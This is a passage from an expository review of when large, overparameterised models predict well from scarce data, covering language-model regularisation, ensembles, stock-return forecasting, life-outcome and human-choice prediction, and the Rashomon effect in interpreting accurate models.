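Their work also shows how weak regularisation can distort a comparison between methods. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, made better use of scarce text than ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with customary weight decay, at 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay in both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two may be equally good.)

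Hiding tokens still helped as an extra form of regularisation. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both the original text and a version with random gaps. When added to strong weight decay, this reduced the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest. They also found that a shortage of text hurt larger models more, even when they were well regularised.

Weight decay mattered much more here than it did for Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason is that a photograph in CIFAR-10 almost determines its label, whereas many different words could follow most passages of text. In theory, linear models also need stronger regularisation when outcomes are noisier.

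### Larger models or more of them

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, give reason to doubt that a single model can keep improving as it grows. They trained models with 30 million to 398 million parameters on up to 400 million tokens, then tested their recommendations with more compute and 100 million tokens. A recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, with a moderate amount of compute. Using more compute for larger models or more passes over the data then made the predictions worse.

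Baron and colleagues therefore estimated how the best settings change with scale. By their formula, the best weight decay rises by about a third when the number of parameters doubles, and by over 80% when the amount of text halves. Adjusting the settings accordingly lowered the loss and delayed the deterioration, but did not prevent it. Baron and colleagues suggest the formula may have become unreliable for models much larger, or trained for much longer, than those used to derive it. If so, better tuning might restore the steady improvement that Kim and colleagues found.

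Ensembles avoided the problem. When Baron and colleagues combined them with adjusted settings, the loss kept falling as they used more computing, to below 3.20. With larger amounts of computing, the recommended size of each network and number of passes under their method stayed almost fixed, and most of the extra computing went to training more networks.

Adding networks to an ensemble and enlarging a single network both increase the total number of parameters, but they have different effects. In these experiments, larger networks overfitted sooner, while averaging over more networks reduced the part of the error that varied between training runs. Curth and colleagues had found a similar difference between using larger trees and using more trees in random forests.

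### Knowledge from other data

A model that makes predictions from a small sample can also draw on what it learned from other data. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a large network that makes predictions for small tables of data. Its developers trained it in advance on millions of synthetic datasets. To analyse a new table, TabPFN processes the rows with known and unknown outcomes together, and predicts the missing outcomes without further changes to its parameters.

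TabPFN has far more parameters than a small table has rows, but it learned them from synthetic datasets before seeing the table. Those datasets provide something like a Bayesian prior for the relations between columns. TabPFN's accuracy is therefore not evidence that a few hundred observations are enough to train a large network from scratch. Its accuracy also depends on how closely the real table resembles the synthetic ones.

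Kim and colleagues got a related result when they further trained an existing three-billion-parameter language model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the whole collection with its original settings. Extra weight decay did not help here, perhaps because the earlier training already constrained the model.

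### Small and large detectors of solar panels

In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) report that larger models did worse when data were scarce. The models had to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs of Madagascar. They were the five YOLO11 object detectors, which share a basic design and range from 2.6 million to 57 million parameters. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi trained them on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 9,000 photographs, at three image resolutions. They planned 180 training runs, with three random seeds for each combination of model, data fraction and resolution.

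They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding panels without raising false alarms. The table gives each detector's best score and its average over the four amounts of data at the lowest and highest resolutions.

| Parameters | Best score | Average, 416 pixels | Average, 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 0.463 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| 9.5 million | 0.469 | 0.421 | 0.448 |
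| 20.1 million | 0.458 | 0.419 | 0.436 |
| 25.4 million | 0.455 | 0.399 | 0.410 |
| 57.0 million | 0.452 | 0.413 | 0.390 |

The best scores differ by only 0.017. At the lowest resolution, the largest detector did slightly better than the smallest. The largest detectors were clearly worse at the highest resolution, but memory limits ruled out some combinations, so the scores at that resolution may not be directly comparable. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi emphasise that the smallest detector was 22 times as efficient as the largest. But they define efficiency as the score divided by the model file size, and the smallest file is 21 times smaller than the largest, so any two similar scores would give a ratio of about that size.

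Still, the study is good evidence that a larger detector brought no benefit under these conditions, which matters to anyone who has to run one on cheap equipment. Even the smallest detector had about 300 parameters per training photograph. Each photograph contains about a dozen labelled objects, so that is still more than 20 parameters per object. The study is therefore not evidence against overparameterised models in general.

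Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi also cite a study of image classification by Brigato and Iocchi, in which smaller networks beat larger ones when data were very scarce. This advantage disappeared at about 160 training images per class on CIFAR-10 and 80 on a dataset of house-number images.

### Why the results differ

Regularisation is one possible reason why size helped the language models but not the detectors. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi used the same learning rate, weight decay and number of training passes for all five detectors. Kim and colleagues' largest model also did worse than a smaller one until they tuned its weight decay. The detector study therefore cannot separate the effect of size from that of settings that may have suited small models better, though nobody has shown that tuning would reverse the order of the detectors.

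Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi prefer a different explanation, that the larger detectors gained nothing from earlier training. All five started from parameters learned on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Before any training on the drone photographs, they scored at most 0.004 at finding solar panels. But COCO has no category for solar panels, so even a detector with useful visual features would have failed this test. A better test would be to train the same detectors from random starting values and see whether they did worse.

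The amount and quality of the data may matter too. Going from half the training set to all of it improved the smallest detector's score by 0.007 and the second-largest detector's by 0.025, which suggests that the larger one was further from its limit. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that a shortage of data harms larger models more. Volunteers rather than experts labelled many of the photographs, and wrong labels especially harm a model that fits its training data closely without enough regularisation.

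Tuning takes many training runs. Kim and colleagues kept adjusting the settings for each model size until no single change improved the result, and Baron and colleagues searched for good settings at 110 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of passes over it. A team that can do only one training run with default settings has good reason to choose a small model, even if a well-tuned large one would predict better.

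### Whether a small model could do as well

Experiments like these can measure the effect of model size under a given training procedure, but they cannot rule out that a small model with a different design or training method might match a large one.

Kim and colleagues used their ensemble of eight networks to generate new text, then trained a single network with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. This method is called distillation. The new network's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for a network of the same size trained in the ordinary way and 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Even when the generated text came from just one network of 300 million parameters, a new network of the same size reached a loss of about 3.43.

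A network with 300 million parameters was therefore large enough to predict this well, but ordinary training on the original text had not found the right parameter values. The improvement in the first case depended on a larger ensemble during training, while the second case needed no larger model at any stage. However, the distilled networks had 1.5 parameters for every token of original text, so these results do not show whether a model with fewer parameters than observations could predict as well.

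## Forecasting markets, lives and human choices

Researchers who train networks on photographs can collect more images or add noise to the labels. Forecasters of stock markets and people's lives have to use whatever data exist, without knowing the process that produced them. Psychologists who predict choices don't know the process either, but they can run more experiments. Researchers have compared large and small models on real outcomes for markets, lives and choices, with different results.

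### Twelve months and 12,000 features

Goyal and Welch found in 2008 that the standard predictors of the stock market's return, such as dividend yields and interest rates, rarely helped on new data. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, used the same predictors and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The *Journal of Finance* published their paper in 2024. Their method has five steps:

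1. Take monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020 and 15 predictors, including inflation and the previous month's return, and put them on comparable scales.
2. Give the predictors random weights, add them up, and take the sine and cosine of the rescaled sum. Doing this 6,000 times turns 15 predictors into 12,000 random features.
3. Fit a ridge regression of returns on these features, using only the latest 12 months.
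4. Forecast the next month's return and invest in proportion to the forecast, betting against the market if it is negative.
5. Move forward one month and start again from the third step.

They repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new random weights, for models with 2 to 12,000 features, and averaged the results. The largest model had 1,000 parameters per observation.

Their main measure of success was the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. It generally rose with the number of features, apart from a dip near 12 features when the penalty was weak. With 12,000 features and a strong penalty, the annual ratio reached 0.47. The forecasts accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in monthly returns, and with weaker penalties most models had larger squared errors than a forecast of zero.

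A strategy can earn money from forecasts with large squared errors because the Sharpe ratio does not depend on the forecasts' scale. Suppose 1% of the variation in returns is predictable, and an investor's forecasts move perfectly with the predictable part but are ten times too large. The squared error is then 80% higher than for a constant forecast of the average return, but the Sharpe ratio is the same as with correctly scaled forecasts.

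The strategy's Sharpe ratio was no higher than the market's. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a market Sharpe ratio of 0.51 over nearly the same period. The claimed benefit is the strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that its exposure to the market does not account for. In Kelly and colleagues' results, the alpha was 2.9 standard errors from zero. With hindsight, an investor who combined the strategy with the market in the best proportions could have reached a Sharpe ratio of about 0.6.

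Most of this success did not require 12,000 features. An unpenalised linear regression on the 15 original predictors failed badly, as expected with only 12 observations, close to the interpolation point. With a strong penalty, the same 15 predictors gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.46. Kelly and colleagues point out that the large model had a smaller worst monthly loss and still earned a significant return after they allowed for the linear strategy. Even so, regularising the linear model improved performance much more than then adding nonlinear features did.

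They also proved that, when the true relation is unknown, expected accuracy and the expected Sharpe ratio rise with the number of features, given the right penalty. An investor should therefore use the largest model she can compute. Like Simon and colleagues' theorem about random features, their theorem compares models within one family. It does not show how much anyone can learn from 12 months of returns.

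### The momentum explanation

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the large model learned almost nothing from those months. With more features than observations, the minimum-norm forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar the predictors were in each past month to their values now. For a very large number of random features of this kind, the similarity of two months approaches

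exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between their predictor values. Two months that are 0.3 apart have a similarity of 0.84, and two that are 1 apart have a similarity of 0.14.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so in a window of only 12 months, the last month is usually the most like the present, and the forecast gives most weight to recent returns. Investors call this strategy momentum because it buys after prices have risen. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months are less like the present and their weights shrink, so the strategy also invests less in turbulent times. The model produces this volatility-timed momentum whether or not momentum is profitable.

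Nagel imitated the large model with a formula that has no fitted coefficients. It gives the last 12 returns weights that decline steadily from 12/78 to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the predictors. On its own, this formula earned a more reliable alpha than the large model. When he controlled for the formula, the large model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

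He then ran two tests on altered data. In the first, he added an artificial component to the returns that made gains tend to follow losses and losses tend to follow gains. A method that learned from the returns should have stopped buying after gains, but the large model kept doing so and its alpha became negative. In the second, he left the returns unchanged and randomly reversed the sign of each month's surprise movement in each predictor. This removed most of the predictors' information about future returns but kept their persistence and volatility. The information ratio, which is alpha divided by its volatility, fell only from 0.255 to 0.228.

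The second test is less decisive than it looks, because volatility may predict returns and Nagel's procedure preserved the volatility. Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test using artificial predictors whose volatility was constant, and the strategy failed. They took this as a sign that the real predictors mattered. Nagel replies that his account also implies this failure, because constant volatility removes the volatility timing. The reversed returns are stronger evidence, because the model had the previous month's return among its inputs and still invested in the wrong direction.

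Kelly and colleagues reported that their strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions and concluded that the model had learned to do so. Nagel's explanation, based on the same mechanism, is that the holdings shrank because the predictors became more volatile.

### The missing intercept and the historical average

Other critics questioned how Kelly and colleagues had measured performance. According to Nagel, Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 sets of random features. Buncic (2025) instead averaged the forecasts across the sets before measuring performance. With this change and an intercept in the regression, larger models no longer did better. Kelly and Malamud reply that an ensemble of many small models is itself a complex model. That is a reasonable defence of complexity, but it also means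 that the number of features in each regression is a poor measure of how complex the overall model is.

The intercept matters because stocks usually rise. Kelly and colleagues left it out, which forces the forecast to be zero when all the features are zero. Kelly and Malamud defended this by arguing that the average monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues point out that the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns average 0.16, about five standard errors from zero. The coefficients on the features therefore have to make up for the missing intercept.

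Guo and colleagues compared the large model with a strategy that forecasts next month's return as the average of the last 12 monthly returns. The table gives results for 1931 to 2020. The t-statistic is the alpha divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic after allowing for the 12-month average |
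|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.51 | – | – |
| 12-month average | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 features, intercept, no penalty | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, intercept, cross-validated penalty | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |
| 12,000 features, no intercept, original penalty | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| The same with centred features | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

When the large model included an intercept, its returns closely followed those of the 12-month average. In 48% of months, cross-validation chose the largest available penalty, which turns the model into that average. The model had a median of about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom by Efron's measure, including one for the intercept. When Guo and colleagues replaced the features with those from other, randomly chosen periods, the strategy did about as well.

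The large model also showed double descent, which can happen even when there is no signal to find. In that case, the excess error of minimum-norm regression is all variance, and it falls from the full noise variance at two features per observation to about a thousandth of that at 1,000 features per observation. An analyst who sees the error fall as features are added might mistake this drop in variance for the model finding more signal.

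The case against the original specification is less complete. Without an intercept, the strategy's correlation with the 12-month average was only 0.50, and a t-statistic of 1.81 doesn't rule out some additional forecasting ability. When returns are this noisy, a non-significant result is also weak evidence of no effect. But the alpha came mainly from the years before 1975, and after that neither the large model nor the 12-month average had a significant alpha.

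### The dispute in 2026

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. They distinguish nominal from effective complexity and propose a "virtue of ensemble complexity". According to Guo and colleagues, they also object that Nagel built his momentum formula after seeing what the large model did, so it was not a strategy that investors already knew. This objection does not apply to the 12-month average, which is an old benchmark.

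In *The Virtue of Complexity*, a presentation from October 2025, Kelly still advised analysts to use as many features as they can compute. He reported that performance also rises with complexity in international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. These results broaden the evidence, but short windows and slowly changing predictors could produce the same momentum strategies in those markets. Even on the original data, there may be little reason to use as many as 12,000 features. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) used 600 with the same 12-month window, because the measured benefits stop at about 50 features per observation.

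The two sides disagree more about this example than about large models in general. Nagel accepts that models with many predictors should often beat artificially small ones if the analyst regularises them properly. He considers a related study by Didisheim and colleagues more promising because it compares thousands of individual shares over 360 months. The model can search decades of data for companies resembling today's, and its results were better with 360 months of data than with 12. Guo and colleagues also leave open the possibility that other machine-learning methods could forecast the market.

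On the evidence so far, the 12-month result shows that a huge model can do little harm, and that its built-in weighting towards similar months happened to suit part of the twentieth century. It doesn't convincingly show that a model with thousands of parameters can extract information from a tiny sample.

### Six outcomes in children's lives

Sociologists held an open competition to test how well people's lives can be predicted. It used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance),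 the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training.

The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing. The 160 teams that made valid submissions used methods ranging from ordinary regression to modern machine learning. There were six times as many variables as training families, so even a linear regression on all the variables would have been overparameterised.

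The organisers scored each entry by R², which is 0 for predicting the training average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For comparison, the organisers fitted a regression with four predictors that an expert had chosen. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries beat this regression only slightly. Errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so the teams usually did badly on the same families.

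These results leave open whether lives are unpredictable or the sample was too small. Suppose that 2,000 uncorrelated survey answers each have a tiny effect on an outcome and together account for 20% of its variation. With 2,000 training families, Hastie and colleagues' formulas imply that even the best ridge regression would capture only about 3 of those 20 percentage points. With 100,000 families, it would capture about 18. One would therefore see a small margin over a model with four variables whether the other variables held no information or held a lot of it spread across many tiny effects.

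In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the missing information by interviewing 40 of the families. They found important events that happened after the last survey used for prediction, and circumstances that the surveys had omitted or measured poorly. A larger model cannot recover this information from the same surveys. Lundberg and colleagues distinguish the irreducible error that results from learning error, which a larger sample could reduce, and expect unpredictability to remain common even with large data sets and complex algorithms.

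### Theories of risky choice

Large models have done better at predicting how people choose between gambles. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment. One option might be a guaranteed $20 and the other a 50% chance of $45. The models had to predict how often people chose each gamble.

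The classical theories give each gamble a value and assume that people tend to choose the higher one. In expected utility theory, the value is

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u is a curve that converts money into satisfaction. Prospect theory replaces pᵢ with π(pᵢ), because people treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Economists and psychologists had proposed many particular curves for u and π. Peterson and colleagues instead had small neural networks learn the curves from the data, while the rest of the theory stayed in place.

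They then removed the theory's restrictions one at a time. One version allowed the value of a gamble to be any function of its outcomes and probabilities. The least restricted network, which could use all the information about both gambles, predicted best. This implies that people judge a gamble partly by comparing it with the alternative. Theories that value each gamble separately cannot represent this, whatever functions they use.

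Peterson and colleagues then looked for a smaller theory that came close to the network's accuracy. They arrived at a mixture of two utility curves and two probability curves, in which the weight of each curve depends on the pair of gambles. A person can plot all four curves, but a neural network still sets the weights.

The finding depends partly on who took part and how. Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the online data with an earlier laboratory study. Online participants' choices were closer to 50:50 even when one gamble was plainly better, which suggests that some were inattentive or guessing. Networks trained on one data set transferred imperfectly to the other. So a network that accurately predicts choices on new problems from the same experiment may have learned features of that experiment as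 well as of human choice.

### Using a large model to repair a small one

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) turned this use of large models into a general procedure in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They applied it to part of the Moral Machine dataset, which contains about 40 million online decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Their small model gave each type of character, such as a child, a doctor or a dog, a fixed value and added up the values on each side.

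The usual way to improve such a model is to examine its largest errors. But each error combines two things:

observed − predicted = (observed − true probability) + (true probability − predicted)

The gap between a model's prediction and the observed share of choices can come from chance or from a fault in the model. Suppose 80% of people would spare one group, and ten people judged the dilemma. The observed share has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a 10-point fault in the model is hard to detect. With millions of dilemmas, most of the largest errors may be due to chance.

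The procedure replaces the observed share with the prediction of a neural network trained on all the decisions. If the network is typically within 3 points of the true probability, a gap of 10 points between the network and the small model probably indicates a real fault in the small model. The researcher looks at the dilemmas with the largest gaps, works out what they have in common, adds a term for it to the small model, and repeats the comparison until the gaps have nearly closed.

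In this way, Agrawal and colleagues found that the small model needed rules, such as ones about sparing one sex or age group over another, as well as values. They also found that people's preference for humans over animals weakened when the human was a criminal, and that people blamed children less than adults for crossing illegally. They checked these effects in new experiments, which was important because the network's mistakes can also produce gaps.

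Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, express the remaining gap as a number:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A theory's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive prediction, such as the average, that the theory achieves. In one data set on how people value lotteries, prospect theory was about 95% complete, so no more complicated theory could improve much on it there. Without this measure, a theory's remaining error could look like a fault when most of it is noise.

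### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues tried to build one benchmark for many kinds of behaviour. Their model, Centaur, is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. Training adjusted only a set of added parameters, about 0.15% of the total, but that is still roughly ten parameters per choice. Centaur also drew on what Llama had already learned from other text.

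In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants it had not been trained on better than the specialised psychological models did. It also predicted well when Binz and colleagues changed a task's story or structure. In a case study, they used Centaur in Agrawal and colleagues' procedure. Another language model had generated a theory that people choose between products with several expert ratings by applying one of two rules of thumb. Comparing this theory with Centaur suggested that people blend the two rules, and a small model with this change predicted about as well as Centaur.

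Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur captures human cognition. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people manage about seven. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to give a particular answer, and Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not yet AlphaFold for the mind*, had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices instead of predicting the next one, and the sequences differed systematically from people's.

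Simulations in Binz and colleagues' own paper partly address the last criticism, because Centaur's behaviour resembled people's in some tasks. Both sets of results may be right, because they concern different experiments and measures. Predicting a participant's next choice is also easier than simulating the participant. For prediction, the model receives the person's real choices up to that point, so its mistakes do not accumulate.

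Centaur's superhuman memory does not disqualify it as a benchmark for theories, because a benchmark does not have to work like a mind. The result with altered instructions is more troubling. If Centaur predicts a choice largely from patterns in the person's earlier answers, a theory that ignores those patterns will predict less accurately than Centaur even if its account of the task is right. A researcher would need to give both models the same information before treating the gap in accuracy as a fault in the theory.

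### Noise, sample size and prior knowledge

A small difference in predictive accuracy between a large model and a small one is informative only if the large model had enough data to learn patterns that the small one can't capture. The table compares the three fields on this point.

| | Stock returns | Life outcomes | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases used for fitting | 12 months | About 2,100 families | Thousands of gamble pairs |
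| Inputs | 15 economic series | 12,942 survey variables | Both gambles, in full |
| Outcome | One return per month | One outcome per family | Average of many choices |
| Gain from the large model | None clear over a 12-month average | Slight, over four variables | Clear, over earlier theories |

Markets, lives and human choices differ most in how noisy their outcomes are. A month's return and a child's school record at 15 each happen only once, but psychologists can give the same gambles to many people and average the results. Averaging makes the outcome more predictable simply by reducing noise. If each person has a 70% chance of choosing a gamble, a single choice has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, while the average of 25 independent choices has a standard deviation of 9.

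Noise and small samples are enough to explain the failure for stock returns. By the omitted-variable result, a predictor that accounts for 1% of the variation in returns improves a least-squares forecast only after about 99 months, even if the analyst knows which predictor to use. Regularisation can lower that threshold, but 12 months is a very short time to learn 12,000 coefficients. Over longer windows, the relation between the predictors and returns may change, for instance when investors learn to exploit it. Because a fitted model understates how much is predictable, *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates a lower bound on the true amount, using up to 20,000 random features.

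A model of risky choice can be given nearly everything about the task, because the experimenter decides what a participant sees, whereas a survey misses much of a family's life. Psychologists also have theories to build on. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin et al., 2019) found that neural networks trained on small sets of human choices did poorly. A network trained first on artificial choices generated by an existing psychological theory, then adjusted to the human data, beat the previous best models. Sociologists had cruder prior knowledge, that earlier hardship predicts later hardship, and four variables were enough to express most of it.

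The three fields differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show which one is decisive. Bourgin and colleagues came closer to isolating a single factor by changing the network's prior training while keeping the human data the same. An equivalent test for life outcomes would require asking far more families the same questions, which would show whether the thousands of unused variables contain many small effects or almost none.

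## Whether good predictors recover the true structure

Real-world forecasts rarely show whether an accurate model has recovered the data-generating process, because nobody knows the process behind, for example, a share price or a teenager's school grades. To find out, researchers compare models that predict equally well, or train a model on data from a process they already know.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

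Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Two correlated predictors are enough to produce it. Suppose that

Y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + ε

where the predictors and the noise ε each have variance 1, and the correlation between the predictors is 0.95. The table gives the expected squared error of four models on new cases, first with this correlation and then without it.

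| Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Error, correlation 0.95 | Error, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.025 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.025 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.100 | 3.0 |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but in one the whole effect comes from x₁ and in the other it comes from x₂. The correct equation predicts only slightly better than either, so an analyst would need about 650 test cases before its expected advantage was twice the standard error. In a training sample of 100, each least-squares coefficient has a standard error of about 0.32, so x₁ may look more important in one sample and x₂ in the next.

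Del Giudice notes that the effect can arise when different algorithms analyse the same data, or when one algorithm analyses slightly different data. He cites a comparison of 179 classification methods on 121 data sets, in which dozens of methods usually did about equally well.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how much the choice of model can affect which variables seem important. It ranks variables by how much worse the trees perform without each one, using either the single best tree or the best 10,000. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.71 on a diabetes data set but −0.22 on one called "bank". Rankings from the best 100 trees agreed much better with those from the best 10,000, with τ of 0.89 and 0.64 on the same two data sets, so averaging over even a modest number of good models removes much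 of the instability.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

All four models seemed similar while the predictors were correlated, but their errors differ greatly once the correlation disappears, as the last column of the first table shows.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this problem in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Accuracy on that data then gives no basis for selecting a model with the right structure, even if such a model is among the most accurate.

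They distinguish this from cases where accuracy and the right structure conflict. In one study they cite, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on ink marks surgeons drew around suspicious ones. The surgeons may have used information missing from the photographs, so the most accurate model for those data had to use the marks. Any well-trained network would probably have had the same fault.

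To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which measure a model's accuracy on different groups of people, on data collected differently, or on altered versions of the same input. Copies with similar scores on the ordinary test often behaved differently on the stress tests, so the change in conditions was not enough to explain the failures.

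They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Their results also suggest that developers may be able to require the right behaviour without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. In such cases there is no trade-off between prediction and truth, but developers cannot identify the better model from ordinary test scores.

### Noise variables that improve predictions

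Analysts often judge a variable's importance by removing it and measuring how much worse the model predicts. *Getting Better from Worse* (Mentch and Zhou, 2020) shows that this can be badly misleading. Its simulations used bagging, which fits decision trees to many random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. The simulated data had 100 observations of an outcome that depended on five variables, plus up to 250 added columns of random numbers.

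When the signal's variance was only 1% of the noise's, predictions kept improving as more random columns were added. With about 25 of them, bagging began to predict better than the best random forest fitted to the original variables. (A random forest is a form of bagging in which each split in a tree considers only some of the variables.) When the signal's variance was 14% of the noise's, adding about 50 random columns improved predictions, but adding more made them worse.

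When the signals were stronger, adding unrelated columns made predictions worse. Adding columns correlated with the original variables sometimes still improved predictions, even though those columns contained no further information about the outcome.

Mentch and Zhou also tested bagging on 14 real data sets, adding noise to the outcomes. Bagging with extra columns, whose number and correlation they tuned, outperformed ordinary bagging on 12 of the data sets. The other two had the most original variables, 468 and 1,142, and many of those variables may already have been mostly noise.

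The random columns help by acting as regularisation. Some splits in each tree use them instead of the real variables, which reduces how much any one variable can influence the average prediction. Useless predictors improved minimum-norm regression for a similar reason.

Removing the random columns lowers accuracy, so they may appear to matter in a significance test. Mentch and Zhou propose a test that keeps its stated false positive rate for noise variables. A simple precaution is to replace a variable with random values instead of deleting it, so that both models have the same number of columns.

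### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Del Giudice's "prediction-explanation fallacy" is using a model optimised for prediction to explain a phenomenon, without considering whether the optimisation made the model worse at explaining it. He does not object to every explanatory use of such models. An explanation reached this way may be correct, but good predictions alone do not justify it.

He argues that the trade-off between truth and predictive accuracy depends on the size of the model. Regularising a model with fewer parameters than observations tends to make its predictions more accurate but the model itself less true. Overparameterised models can have low bias and still predict well, but they are hard to understand, so he sees the main conflict for them as between accuracy and interpretability.

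The first half of this claim fits the regression examples, but the second half overstates how well large models recover the true structure. Del Giudice reasons that an overparameterised model with low bias represents the structure of the phenomenon internally, though in a convoluted form. But low bias in predictions does not guarantee the right coefficients. In the two-predictor example, a model that ignores x₂ has a squared bias of only 0.025.

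Good predictors can also have high bias, as tuned ridge regression did in the example with a thousand small effects. An overparameterised model may therefore be both hard to understand and wrong about the true structure.

### Sex differences in the brain

Del Giudice's main examples come from neuroscience. Algorithms can usually tell male from female brain scans with over 90% accuracy, or 60–70% after researchers adjust for total brain volume. Some researchers then treat the regions an algorithm relied on as the regions where the sexes differ most.

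In one study, Luo and colleagues reached 97% accuracy and reported that the main differences lay in a few regions. But their algorithm assumed that only a few features mattered, so it would tend to pick out a few regions even if the differences were widespread.

In a 2021 preprint, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues drew the opposite inference. They trained five types of classifier to predict sex from the volumes of brain regions, with accuracies of 86–90%. Each classifier gave every person a probability of being male, and the average correlation between classifiers' probabilities was .87. But the classifiers appeared to rely on very different regions. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues took this as evidence against universal male and female brain types.

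The two-predictor example shows why this conclusion does not follow. Both predictors have real, constant effects, but an accurate model may give weight to either one or both. The volumes of brain regions are also correlated, partly because larger brains tend to have larger regions. Different classifiers can therefore use different regions whether or not the sexes differ consistently in all of them.

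To compare the classifiers, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained simpler models, known as surrogate models, to predict the classifiers' scores from the regional volumes. Like the classifiers, the surrogates selected among correlated regions, which may have caused some of the disagreement between the rankings. Two of the classifiers had scores that correlated at .99, and their surrogates did identify similar regions, but such similar scores make this an unusually easy case.

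Del Giudice says there are other reasons to reject the idea that two uniform brain types exist. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues acknowledged the problems he raised and partly changed their analysis in the published version. A better way to find out which regions differ is to estimate the average difference in each region directly and check whether it recurs in new samples. Another study that Del Giudice discusses used classifiers only to predict sex and mapped the differences with a separate descriptive analysis.

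He finds the same mistake in research on emotion. Several studies identified emotions from brain activity, but the most predictive patterns varied from study to study. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said such findings were perhaps the strongest evidence for her theory that emotions have no dedicated brain mechanisms. The theory may be right, but predictive patterns can vary even when the underlying brain activity is stable, especially in studies with only 10 to 48 participants.

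### Taxi routes through Manhattan

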